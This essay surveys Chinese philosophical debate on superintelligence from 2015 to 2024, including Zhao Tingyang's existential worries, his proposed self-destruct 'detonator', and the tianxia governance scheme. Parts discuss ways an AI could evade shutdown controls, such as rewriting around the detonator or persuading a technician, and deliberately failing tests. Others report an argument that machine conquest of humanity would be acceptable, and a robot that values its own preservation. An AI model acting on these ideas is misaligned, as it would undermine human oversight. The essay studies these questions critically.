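# Chinese philosophers on superintelligence and the singularity, 2015 to 2024

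## How superintelligence became a question for Chinese philosophers, 2015 to 2017

Superintelligence (超级智能) is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Between 2015 and 2024, philosophers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at Chinese universities argued over whether machines could surpass humans, whether a machine could become conscious of itself, and whether humanity would then be in danger. The debate up to the end of 2017 followed a series of translated books and two famous Go matches, and was mostly about whether a program that beats the best human players is anything more than a tool.

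The singularity (奇点) is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and humans can no longer predict its further growth. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word, expected it in 2045. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Engineers often use "strong AI" to mean a machine with general, human-level ability, but in these philosophers' texts it means a machine with a mind of its own. Weak AI only performs tasks, so a machine could outdo people at everything and still count as weak if it had no mind. Much of the early debate goes wrong by confusing these two meanings of "strong AI".

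The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is the state's central research body for the humanities and social sciences. Its Institute of Philosophy publishes 哲学动态 (*Philosophical Trends*), where Zhao Tingyang's 2018 essay on the near and distant dangers of AI appeared. The editors of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法通讯) describe its field as the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural study of science and technology. The journal's name comes from an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels, and in China "dialectics of nature" was long the name for the philosophy of science. In February 2018 the journal published *人工智能的极限与未来* ("The limits and future of artificial intelligence").

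### Translated books and two Go matches

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in Chinese in 2011. In 2015 CITIC Press published the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that humans dominate the planet because their brains have some capabilities that other animals' brains lack, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to exceed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way, whether or not the machines could feel anything. The one advantage humans have is that they move first.

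AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, then beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in the Zhejiang town of Wuzhen. That same month *Homo Deus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's book on the human future, topped the Chinese non-fiction bestseller list, according to *Leggere il futuro nella Cina di oggi*, an essay in the Italian journal Sinosfere. CITIC had published this book too. A few weeks earlier the physicist Stephen Hawking had told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The science site Zhishifenzi published the talk as *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017).

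Harari lectured in Beijing on 6 July 2017. Two weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, completed on 8 July. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners also wanted research on the ethics of AI and on "robot alienation". They stressed employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Philosophers who wanted to work on AI could now cite a state plan that called for such research.

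### AlphaGo as a tool

Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou who had founded a human-machine laboratory there, and the doctoral student Peng Xiaoyun gave an early and unusually confident answer in *How Will "Strong Artificial Intelligence" Change the World?* (2016). Six of the paper's 23 notes cite the new CITIC edition of Bostrom. The notes also cite reports on Go from the end of January 2016, when AlphaGo's defeat of the European champion was in the news, weeks before the Lee match.

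Zhai and Peng argue that AlphaGo is still a tool, because people build machines to exceed human ability in some respect and AlphaGo just does so in one more. In their view it "learns" only metaphorically. It adjusts itself and accumulates the results, which is still a tool's ability and therefore weak AI. If such a machine went out of control, it would do so in basically the same way as aircraft, high-speed trains, dams and nuclear plants, so they consider the moral problems old ones too. They mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to turn human values into program code, and see in it the same worry they had already raised about virtual reality, that a few people might use a technology to damage the freedom and dignity of the rest. They want development to be open, beyond the monopoly of power and capital, and they want philosophers, artists and social scientists to take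 part.

They also expected weak AI to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must tell which is which. They say passing has no bearing on intentionality (the way a thought is about something) or on qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Language models have since fooled judges in tests of this kind, as they predicted, but what this shows is still disputed. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) describes one camp that takes a pass as a sign of thinking and another that accepts that machines can pass but denies that this makes them intelligent. Zhai and Peng belong to the second. Deng and Zhang object in *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence* that Turing never claimed a pass would show a machine to be intelligent. If they are right, there was less to refute than people supposed. The most interesting defence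 of the test comes from Wang Huaping (2023), at Zhai's own university. In *The Turing Test and Social Cognition*, Wang maintains that a machine could pass only with social-cognitive abilities on a par with a human's, and that these are the key to real intelligence. That may be right, but a machine might have every social skill and still feel nothing, so Wang's argument does not answer Zhai and Peng's point about qualia.

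The step from "no mind" to "no new kind of danger" is much weaker. A dam can burst, but it does not search for a way around its engineers. AlphaGo already searched, within the rules of Go, for moves that its makers could not have found. Bostrom's gorilla argument applies to a far more capable search outside a board game, whether or not the system has a mind. Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticizes the tool view on similar grounds in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*. Yang denies that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence form one continuous line of better and better tools, and locates a first break where the tool becomes an agent. A year later, a Fudan policy report by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, used the phrase "the age of superintelligence" in its title and had a CASS scholar among its advisers.

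Zhai and Peng hold that machines will remain tools, surpassing humans only in certain respects, until machine-building enters the field of quantum mechanics. Their notes cite an article by Zhai and Li Feng on the predicament of physicalism, the doctrine that everything mental is physical. They also cite experiments that looked for a link between consciousness and the collapse of a quantum state (the passage from many possible outcomes to a single one). Zhai and Peng put the point more soberly in their English abstract, writing that without a breakthrough in explaining the mind, the question of whether AI is gaining on human intelligence lacks a necessary premise.

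Zhai and Peng make their boldest claim in the last note. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn had written that one can never know whether another person really has intelligence or only seems to. Zhai and Peng answer that quantum entanglement at a distance is very likely an effective way to solve this "problem of other minds" without relying on subjective judgement. It is hard to see how it could be. Measurements on entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are, but the correlation carries no message and is only another outward sign. To treat it as a mark of consciousness, an experimenter would first have to know that conscious beings, and only they, produce it. That requires an independent way of recognising consciousness, and whether we have one is the original problem.

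### A machine with a mind

If the breakthrough did happen, Zhai and Peng would completely reverse their position. They argue that a machine with a mind would be neither a tool nor a machine. Its personality would be equal in structure to a human one, and it ought to have the rights, moral standing and social dignity that people have now. They would consider this breakthrough the true singularity, rather than a gain in computing power alone.

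Zhai and Peng respond to the fear that such beings might turn on humanity and destroy it with what they call "reproduction ethics". They argue that humans would have brought new subjects into existence without designing their individual traits, as parents do. The new beings would therefore be humanity's own descendants by another route, and their replacing their elders would be evolution rather than a catastrophe. Even if the "post-humans" rose up and conquered the "pre-humans", Zhai and Peng argue, it would resemble past conquests of one group of people by another and would not be the end of humankind. In their view, to fear it is to mistake a private sentiment for a valid value judgement.

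The argument has some grandeur but at least two flaws. Parents do not design their children, but children are born with human needs and grow up among humans, whereas the builders of an artificial mind would have to choose what it wants or leave that to luck. The appeal to past conquests is even stranger. People who died in them did not suffer less because their killers were human, and nobody thinks the conquests were acceptable for that reason. Calling the victors "descendants" assumes that something of value survives, but a critic would want to know what the descendants are like.

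### Who wanted a brake

On 8 July 2017, the day the State Council completed its plan, more than 300 people in Shanghai heard two humanists debate artificial intelligence with two scientists. The newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报), which hosted the event, printed the exchange ten days later under the headline *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* (roughly, "AI: sprint for originality, brake for ethics"; 2017). The humanists were Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Yu Hai, a professor of social development at Fudan. The scientists were Lin Longnian, a brain scientist at East China Normal University, and Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan.

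Wei had opened the afternoon with a lecture on how little AI could do, which Wenhui Daily (2017) printed separately. Wei said a computer could not solve the old schoolroom puzzle of chickens and rabbits in a cage, with ten heads and thirty legs, if it was given in plain words instead of equations. A program that sat the mathematics paper of the university entrance examination that June had scored only 105 points because so many of the questions came as text. AlphaGo had succeeded because Go has a regular board, clear rules and a large stock of recorded games, and few real-life problems have all three.

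This was a fair account in 2017, but it did not anticipate what came next. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, showing that the recorded games were unnecessary. Chatbots can now solve the chicken-and-rabbit puzzle too (five chickens, five rabbits).

Jiang was the most fearful. He noted that AI experts say new technology creates new jobs, but also that machines will be able to take over more than 90 per cent of jobs, and he asked whether the new jobs would be among them. He expected mass unemployment, then irreversible instability, and in the end perhaps the destruction of humanity by AI. His doubt about the new jobs is reasonable, but the last step has little support, because unemployment can break a society apart without machines harming anyone. Jiang also distrusted gentler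 futures. If people merged with machines and someone could implant memories in them, he argued, they might no longer know who they were, which he considered a mild form of extermination. He compared AI research to raising a tiger on the grounds that it is still small, and wanted to stop some technologies at the source.

Yu Hai worried more about humanity's standing. He placed AlphaGo in a series of blows to human pride after Copernicus, Marx and Freud (Freud's own list has Darwin where Yu puts Marx). Yu also quoted the line in the *Book of Changes* that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life, and concluded that an AI that led to human extinction would violate the highest principle.

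Lin put the odds at fifty-fifty that humans would wipe out intelligent machines or be wiped out by them. Jiang asked why anyone should develop them at all. Lin replied that if China stopped, American and British scientists would carry on, and China would again be the backward country that others beat. He added that the harm science does comes from those who use it, and that fear does nothing for a nation's survival. Wei was franker, saying that while the risk is small or still controllable, researchers think mainly about whether the thing can be done.

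Jiang conceded the main point, that if China did not develop AI, others would. He classed AI as a contentious technology that China cannot at present avoid developing, and said he would pursue military AI in the spirit of the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. Although he described himself as a pessimist, his position therefore set no limit on the research that matters most. Wei, the computer scientist, made the concrete proposal. He said that AI needed a limit like the ones the law already placed on cloning. Research could imitate human calculation, reasoning and memory, but might have to stop at consciousness. Lin immediately disagreed, calling conscious robots a major future direction in which every country would invest heavily.

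Wei's line would be difficult to enforce. He told the audience that consciousness was one of four basic unsolved problems of science, and Jiang pointed out that an ill-intentioned AI might deliberately fail the Turing test to avoid alarming anyone. A regulator would need the sort of consciousness detector that Zhai and Peng had hoped to get from entanglement. The line may also be in the wrong place. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, the Chinese engineers Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) listed uncontrollable consciousness as one source of danger in artificial general intelligence, but they also listed models that nobody can interpret and unreliable algorithms and hardware, none of which requires a mind.

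Yu assumed the opposite when replying to an engineer in the audience. The engineer said that Harari, speaking in Beijing two days earlier, had predicted that inorganic beings would gradually bring the organic human species to an end. Yu answered that Harari concedes machines have intelligence but no consciousness, so his prediction fails unless he tacitly assumes that they are conscious after all. But it is unclear why replacing humans would require consciousness, since a virus can kill people without it.

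In a public dialogue with the Buddhist monk Jiqun in February 2018, Zhou Guoping, a CASS philosopher and popular essayist, defended an extreme version of the view that AI is only a tool. They agreed that a machine can at most imitate feeling, and Zhou added that no tool can surpass the humans who made it. He argued that a car outruns people and an aircraft flies, yet neither is superior to them. These examples don't establish his claim. A car does surpass its makers in speed, and we don't rank it above them because it does only this and a driver decides where it goes. Both conditions could fail to hold for a machine that worked across many fields and chose its own route. Having a maker doesn't limit what a machine can do either, since pupils can surpass their teachers. Zhou also ruled out machine creativity in philosophy, science and religion. Harari had been more careful in *In a tech world*,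 an interview with Wang Kaihao (2017), where he said "we cannot be certain" that artistic creation will stay beyond AI forever.

Yuan Wei later gave the tool view a Marxist form in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, arguing that the mode of production decides whether AI serves people or harms them. Zhou's CASS colleague Zhao Tingyang was already moving away from the tool view. At a Peking University workshop on 27 December 2017, he asked whether human beings need AI to work for them, as cars and aircraft do, or to think for them. The Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop* describes the event as a kind of meeting between scientists and philosophers that was still rare in China.

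## Zhao Tingyang on the near and distant dangers of AI

Zhao Tingyang, born in Guangdong in 1961, is a political philosopher at the CASS Institute of Philosophy. He is best known for reviving the ancient concept of tianxia (天下, "all under heaven") as a plan for a world political system that includes every people. In 2018 he published a long essay in *Philosophical Trends* that divided the dangers of AI into near worries (近忧) and distant concerns (远虑). The terms echo a saying in the *Analects* of Confucius that people who give no thought to what is far off will find worries close at hand.

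Zhao's near worries are about machines that remain tools. His distant worry is super AI (超级人工智能), his term for an AI that surpasses general AI in function and is also conscious of itself. He repeated much of his reasoning in English in 2021, where he treated gene editing as a second danger of the same kind.

### Four near worries

Zhao's essay reached English readers through a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford. In *The Bostrom of China?* (2018), Ding lists Zhao's four near-term worries as the paradox of the self-driving car, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons.

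Zhao distinguishes the self-driving car from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The cases do differ in important ways. The person at the switch did not plan to be there and decides once, whereas a manufacturer decides years ahead, for every car it sells, whom the car should hit if it has to hit someone. The buyer is also one of the people at risk, and can agree that cars should spare the greater number but still refuse to buy one that would kill its owner to do so. If every buyer reasons this way, the cars on the road will follow a rule that hardly anyone would have chosen for the whole city.

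Zhao is less worried about unemployment than Jiang Xiaoyuan was in Shanghai the year before. Industrialization, automation and the internet each destroyed jobs and then created others, with fewer people in production and more in services and knowledge work, and he expects the same to happen again. This induction from three cases has an obvious weakness, because language models now do the kind of service and knowledge work that absorbed displaced workers before.

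Ding also mentions Zhao's view that Marx failed to predict high technology. Marx did imagine, in the *Grundrisse* notebooks, a factory where the worker merely watches over the machinery. But he expected the industrial working class to overturn capitalism, and there is no such class to organize in a factory with hardly any workers.

Zhao worries more about the loss of work itself than about lost wages. He thinks human life depends on three kinds of bodily experience, namely labour, dealings with other people, and entertainment. If machines took over the first two, people would have only entertainment left. They would be free of poverty but would have nothing to do that mattered. Go is a partial counterexample, since people still play it seriously although no human can beat the best programs. Zhao could answer that nobody depends on a game of Go, and that labour gets its value from being needed.

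His argument about estrangement starts from there. If a technical system supplied every service a person could want, nobody would need anybody else. People would lose interest in one another, and since he believes the meaning of a life comes largely from other people, life would lose its meaning too. The argument is strongest for neighbours and colleagues, whose ties often begin in mutual usefulness, and weaker for parents, whose love for a baby rarely depends on its being useful to them.

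AI weapons fit badly with the rest of Zhao's position. He maintains that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful. Yet an autonomous weapon without self-awareness can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier or respond to a false alarm with a real attack. If he replied that the people who deploy the weapon are at fault, he would be right, but its lack of self-awareness would not make the harm any smaller.

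### A change in humanity's standing

Zhao accepts much of the tool view that Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun had defended, and sees no threat in AlphaGo Zero, self-driving cars or robots with many skills. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) locates the danger in a machine's self-consciousness rather than its capacity. He reasons that free will and self-awareness make every evil deed possible for humans, and that a being that had both and was stronger than humans would be more dangerous than they are.

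He then distinguishes two kinds of upgrade. A technological upgrade improves what a thing can do, while an existential upgrade turns it into a higher kind of being. Many viruses, fish and reptiles have become nearly perfect at what they do without becoming a higher kind of being. Faster computation therefore does not guarantee a singularity, and Zhao doubts that a Turing machine (the abstract model of a computer that follows fixed rules step by step) could achieve an existential upgrade by itself. Scientists would probably have to build that upgrade in. Yang Qingfeng, writing seven years after Zhao's essay, also describes an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) and treats it as a break in AI's development.

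If the leap did happen, a super AI would rule humans, who until now have set the terms of their own existence. Zhao says this would be true even of a benevolent AI, under which people could go on living but would have lost their sovereignty and their value as a kind of being. He calls such a change ontological (存在论), meaning that it concerns what exists and in what manner. He compares it with the story of creation, in which God could safely give humans free will because God remained infinitely stronger, whereas humans propose to give free will to something stronger than themselves.

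Zhao's view is almost the reverse of Zhai and Peng's "reproduction ethics", which welcomed conscious machines as humanity's descendants even if they conquered their makers. Zhao's argument is stronger on one point, because he asks what would happen to the people still alive. But he makes the loss sound more uniform than it would be. Most people in history have lived under rulers they did not choose, and their lives had value. Under a super AI, people could lose the hope of ever replacing their ruler, which seems the more serious complaint.

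The weakest step in Zhao's argument is the claim that machines without self-awareness always stay under control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far faster than he had intended and jammed thousands of machines before anyone could stop it. Morris lost control of it within hours, even though it had no self-awareness. People cleaned it up within days, so the case shows that such a program can escape its maker's control, but not that one could end humanity.

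### Why endless progress is a bad gamble

Zhao takes his standard from the *Book of Changes*, which Yu Hai had also quoted in Shanghai. Its term *shengsheng* (生生) means roughly that life should continue and flourish. The early inventions it records, such as nets, ploughs, boats and houses, all served that end, and Zhao thinks the same end limits what people may make. New technology has given humans more control over their future, but since 1945 it has also given them the means to end it. He concludes that nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species or its civilization, whatever its benefits.

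Zhao gives no numbers, but simple arithmetic shows what his argument must assume. Suppose that each generation of a dangerous technology carries an independent one per cent chance of ruin. The chance of surviving *n* generations is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after a hundred generations and 5 per cent after three hundred. If the series never ends, the chance of survival approaches zero, and any benefits gained along the way can't be enjoyed after ruin.

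The argument depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk began at one per cent and halved with each generation because people learned from every step, the chance of surviving an endless series of generations would be about 98 per cent. Zhao has a reason to expect no such learning with super AI, since people who have lost control of their future cannot try again. His rule against gambling has a further difficulty, which is that every available option may be a gamble. A society that refuses every dangerous invention still faces plagues and asteroids, and it may need powerful technology to survive them.

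Zhao argues that people continue developing AI despite its dangers because they are pursuing an irrational goal by rational means. Each technological improvement is sensible to want, but he thinks the goal behind the improvements is to turn humans into something like gods. This goal has a long history. Medieval scholars studied creation to understand God, found that humans were the most remarkable thing in it, and so prepared the way for thinkers who put humanity in God's place. Modern people then claimed the right to define themselves, first through education and eventually through gene editing and AI. Just as the religious thirst for knowledge produced the people who toppled religion, the wish for unlimited self-creation may produce beings that topple the human subject, so it amounts to a wish for one's own removal.

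Few engineers would recognize themselves in this story, since most of them want a cure, a salary or a lead over a competitor. Zhao's second explanation doesn't depend on a hidden wish for godhood. He argues that choices that are rational for each person or country often add up to something irrational for everyone, and that modern societies put the individual's interest first. Lin Longnian gave an example of this reasoning in 2017 when he said that if China stopped, American and British scientists would carry on. Zhao also argues that modern finance relies on confidence in future growth, which depends mainly on new technology, so a halt would threaten finance as well as the laboratories.

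### Energy and the detonator

Zhao argues against trying to make AI safe by giving it good values. Humans disagree about values, so a machine that learned one set would oppose the people who held another. A super AI would also have interests of its own, and would probably treat a moral code written for humans' benefit as a virus and delete it. He would rather it had no desires, emotions or values at all. Similarly, in the novel *Journey to the West*, the gods cannot feel safe from the Monkey King even when he is trapped under a mountain, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha.

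The two halves of this argument are inconsistent. A machine that deletes a moral code for the sake of its own freedom already wants something. A machine that wanted nothing would have no motive to delete the code or do anything else, and nobody would pay to build it.

By 2021 Zhao had set four minimum conditions for humans and super AI to coexist. The first is energy so plentiful, from highly efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion, that humans and machines need not compete for it. This would remove one cause of war, but Zhao identifies another in power, status and prestige. He argues that these are worth having only because few people have them, so abundance cannot make them equally shared. He therefore fears that a privileged class will keep longer lives and enhanced intelligence for itself, and that the rest will prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. The same reasoning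 applies between humans and machines, because only one side can have the final say over whether the other is switched off, however much energy there is.

His second condition is a device inside the machine that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. He calls it the "Gödelian Program Detonator", after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is meant to work like this:

1. If the AI tries to modify or delete its program, the attempt triggers an irreversible order to self-destruct.
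2. If the AI tries to modify or delete the detonator, that attempt triggers the same order.
3. The detonator refers to itself in the manner of Gödel's famous sentence, so that even an AI able to reflect on its whole system could not resolve it.

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with fixed, checkable rules and enough arithmetic contains a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. He constructed a sentence that states, in effect, that it cannot be proved within the system. Zhao hopes that a detonator with this self-referential form would be a blind spot that the machine could never reason its way past.

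Gödel's theorem would not stop a machine from erasing the detonator's code. The theorem limits what a system can prove, and a program can erase a line of code without proving anything about it. Even within logic, the blind spot can be moved. A mathematician can add the unprovable sentence as a new axiom, and the enlarged system then proves that sentence but has a different unprovable one. A machine that can rewrite its rules can do the same. It could also leave its own program untouched and write a second one without a detonator, or persuade a technician to remove the device. A detonator also gives a self-conscious machine a new reason to fear its makers, so the second condition works against the first.

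An even more basic problem is that the device would destroy a super AI instead of making it safe to coexist with. For Zhao, a self-conscious AI is one that can examine and change its own rules, so a working detonator would go off the moment the machine first did what makes it a super AI.

Zhao calls the detonator a philosophical fancy, and his third condition is to allow for its failure. A reflective machine might have an unforeseen ability to crack human programming, and a deranged one might set off the detonator on purpose once people depended on the machine for survival. His fourth condition is a ban on all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection, the only method he considers completely safe. Safety would then depend entirely on an authority that could enforce the ban.

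### Who would enforce the limit

That authority is the tianxia system. Zhao's *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* describes a world moving beyond failed states to a failed world order. He traces the alternative to the Zhou dynasty, about 3,000 years ago, and gives it three principles. First, the world becomes a single political interior, so that no country can leave outsiders to bear the harm it causes. Second, reducing mutual hostility takes priority over maximizing one's own gain. Third, under what he calls "Confucian improvement", one person's position may improve only if everyone else's does too. This is stricter than the economists' Pareto improvement, which requires only that nobody ends up worse off.

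*Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, includes the objections Zhao met at the Free University of Berlin on 4 November 2019. Luise Müller of Dresden University of Technology asked the most important question, which was how such cooperation would begin and what would keep it stable. She used the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch a deer. Each hunter therefore needs some assurance that the others will not leave to chase hares. Müller asked whether a central power would punish deserters or whether Zhao was relying on altruism.

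Zhao answered that stable rules come either from long custom or from a strong authority. He said that altruists are too few to sustain an order, and he trusts neither rulers nor crowds. He admitted that he lacked the wisdom to offer a practical strategy and that his logic of cooperation was purely theoretical. He thought that predicting social change was probably harder than predicting earthquakes.

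This is disarming and might be enough for a theory of justice. But it is a nearly fatal flaw in a plan to control AI, because tianxia must work in practice, and must do so before anyone builds the machine. The AI race is also a harder problem than Müller's example, in which a hunter who deserts gets a hare, worth less than a share of the deer. A country that secretly breaks a ban on super AI may hope to win everything.

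The closest Zhao came in Berlin to proposing an institutional mechanism was "smart democracy". The people would vote on what they want, and two committees of respected scholars, one from the sciences and one from the humanities, would approve or veto the result according to whether it is feasible. The committees might veto a dangerous experiment, but the 2017 debate in Shanghai gives little reason to assume that eminent scientists would do so. Lin wanted conscious robots, and even Jiang, a humanist who was frightened of AI, supported military AI.

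Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel doubted that the new principles were needed. He said that self-interested people can learn to restrain themselves because others exclude cheats from cooperation. Zhao replied that cooperation based on full trust brings larger gains and takes almost no effort to arrange, and gave the example of Chinese villagers who took turns to bring in one another's harvest without counting the hours. But villagers can see who has turned up, while states that distrust each other would need inspectors. States have carried out inspections under nuclear weapons treaties, though imperfectly, without a world government. Such treaties look like a more promising start than waiting for tianxia.

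If the authority did arise, it would have to decide which research was too dangerous. Rivals would fight over that decision, according to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, because whoever defines "unacceptable risk" shapes industrial advantage, markets and even the world order. At the Berlin meeting, Sun Xiangchen of Fudan raised a related worry from history, that tianxia had never existed except as an ideal and that the empires which later used its name were despotic in practice. Zhao replied that the principle matters more than how well the Zhou kings had applied it. That is a fair defence of a concept, but the principle provides no safeguards against abuse by officials, which a body with the right to inspect every laboratory on earth would need.

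### "The Bostrom of China?"

Ding first heard of Zhao when a friend passed on the essay. He devoted a full issue of his newsletter to it, linked to a complete translation, and wanted to "dispel once and for all" the fiction that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. At the time he worked on China for the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, so it was natural for him to ask the question in his title.

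Zhao and Bostrom are most alike in their politics. Both regard superintelligence as an existential risk and look to worldwide institutions. Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), which Zhu Xiaohu translated into Chinese, is about how to stabilize a civilization that its own inventions may wreck, and Zhu's foreword stresses preventive policing and global governance. But Zhao hopes a superintelligence will have no goals, while Bostrom hopes to give it the right ones. As Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) notes, this is why people sometimes call Bostrom's control problem the "value alignment problem".

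Zhao returned to the subject in a short book, *人工智能的神话或悲歌* ("The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence"), which the Commercial Press published in 2022. According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, the title means that the rise of super AI would be a new myth, but an elegy when told from the human side. In the first chapter, Zhao calls the distant danger "de-existence", the possibility that the existence of AI puts an end to ours. In the second, he keeps both the self-destruct mechanism and tianxia, which he now presents as the only system able to manage the world's technological risks. Zhou's summary of that chapter contains no new answer to Müller. In the third, Zhao discusses self-reflection and considers what a machine could do once it had invented a language as versatile as human speech.

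## Whether a machine could become self-conscious

Zhao's fear of super AI depends on his definition of self-consciousness (自我意识) as the capacity to think about one's own thinking. In January 2019 he asked in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* how a machine could acquire this capacity. Qin Zizhong (2022), of the School of Marxism at Hainan University, replied in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("Mind and limits of artificial intelligence"). Qin broadly accepts Zhao's definition but objects that Zhao neither shows how a machine would become self-conscious nor offers a way to tell when it had. Qin tries to supply both.

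### Why Zhao looks for the mind in language

Zhao holds that a self-conscious being needs two abilities. First, it must be able to express each thing and everything, so that anything can become an object of its thought and its consciousness is as large as the world. Second, it must be able to think about consciousness itself. It can then work out the rules and assumptions behind its own thinking, and so learn the limits of thinking.

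Zhao looks for both functions in language because people can use a natural language to talk about anything, including the language itself. They compile dictionaries of all its words and write its grammar in its own sentences. Zhao suspects that Turing had this in mind when he chose conversation as his test. Zhao thinks a machine could do whatever it wanted once it could invent an all-purpose language of its own, equal in capacity to a human one. According to Zhou, Zhao adds in his 2022 book that the machine could use this language to reinterpret, rebuild and redefine every program.

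Language may well be necessary for this kind of reflection, but having a language is not the same as reflecting. A chatbot can write a decent grammar of Chinese and a sensible paragraph about the limits of its own reasoning, but few people would take the paragraph as proof that it had examined its own thinking, because it has learned from so many similar paragraphs by humans. Later in 2019, Jiang argued in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness* that Chinese philosophers had to distinguish the two concepts before they could know what they were debating. Zhao's definition is open to that complaint, since some of the mental abilities it lists may require only intelligence.

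Zhao thinks present machines lack the second function, because no algorithm, however powerful, can change a machine's preset rules by itself. People who meet a problem outside their rules can revise the rules, invent new ones or leave the problem alone. Zhao says a Turing machine can work out the ten-thousandth decimal of pi. If asked for the last decimal, it will calculate for ever, whereas a person would see that the task is absurd and stop.

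Zhao supports this with Gödel's work. A mathematical system can yield every theorem provable within it, but on Zhao's account it never produces a statement about itself on its own. Gödel had to impose self-reference on arithmetic by giving every formula a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. Zhao infers that a Turing machine will not begin to reflect on itself unless someone makes it.

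Neither argument is convincing. A programmer can program a machine to stop after a set time, and a chatbot asked for the last decimal of pi replies that there isn't one. Programs that rewrite parts of their own code have existed for decades. Zhao could answer that the rule governing the rewriting stays fixed, but so do the physical laws governing a person's brain cells when she changes her mind.

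The appeal to Gödel has a different fault. A program that lists the theorems of arithmetic will eventually print one that, read through Gödel's code, states that if the system is consistent, then a certain sentence has no proof in it. The program does not understand that this theorem is about the system it is working in, but nobody can derive from Gödel's theorem which things are capable of understanding.

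Zhao traces all hostility to human desires and values, so he warns against letting AI learn them. This warning is hard to reconcile with his interest in language. Language models learn language from texts people wrote, and people write a great deal about what they want, fear and approve of. A model can learn about envy without becoming envious, but if it has learned to continue an envious person's sentences, it may also act as that person would if someone gives it the means.

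### Qin's robot forester

Qin divides the mind into cognition, feeling and consciousness. He says that intelligence is only the cognitive part and that AI imitates only this part, citing a 2019 article on the artificial mind by Ni Liangkang, a specialist in phenomenology (the study of lived experience). He leaves open the possibility that a machine could also have feeling and consciousness, since he sees no necessary tie between consciousness and organic chemistry.

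He considers Zhao's first function already achievable. He argues that a computer language can express infinitely many things and can therefore express everything. This does not follow, since there are infinitely many even numbers and none of them is odd. His fallback argument, that a machine may need only a language that can express enough, is better.

Reflection is the harder part. Qin thinks it could develop if programmers fixed some of a machine's goals and left it free to adjust the others. He imagines a robot choosing between two routes to its goal, a safe one and one on which it has an even chance of losing an arm. If it chooses the safe route by itself, he says, its judgement is functionally close to that of a self-conscious person. He attributes this choice to "unsupervised learning", but engineers use that term for finding patterns in unlabelled data. Training by reward is called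 reinforcement learning, and a robot trained that way may protect its arm merely because it earns more reward with both arms.

Qin wants a new test because he thinks the Turing test encourages tricks for fooling the judge and cannot detect whether a machine looks inward. He bases his own test on the idea that orders of value guide a mind. If *xRy* means "*x* is at least as good as *y*", such an order must be connected (for any *x* and *y*, either *xRy* or *yRx*) and transitive (if *xRy* and *yRz*, then *xRz*). The machine has to weigh "goal value" (what it achieves) against "self-value" (what happens to it). When the two conflict, it should settle for a satisfactory course, and it must also cope with surprises. It passes if independent judges can hardly ever tell its work from that of ordinary people in the same situation.

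His example is Azhi (阿智), a robot forester built on the same principles as AlphaGo. Azhi ranks its teammates above wild animals, and wild animals above trees. It also ranks its own program above its body, and its body above its arms. Goal value runs from 0 to 10 and self-value from −10 to 0. Azhi acts in two steps, and it can take each second action only if it took the matching first action.

| Step | Action | Goal value | Self-value | Total |
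|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | −10 (program destroyed) | 0 |
| First | 2 | 6 | −1 (lower efficiency) | 5 |
| First | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2-1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3-1 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Second | 4-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always takes action 1 pursues its goal with no regard for itself, and Qin considers it to have no self-consciousness. A robot that takes action 4 and then 4-1 keeps itself safe but achieves nothing. Qin rules out this second case because people do not develop AI for that purpose, though he admits that this reason has nothing to do with self-consciousness.

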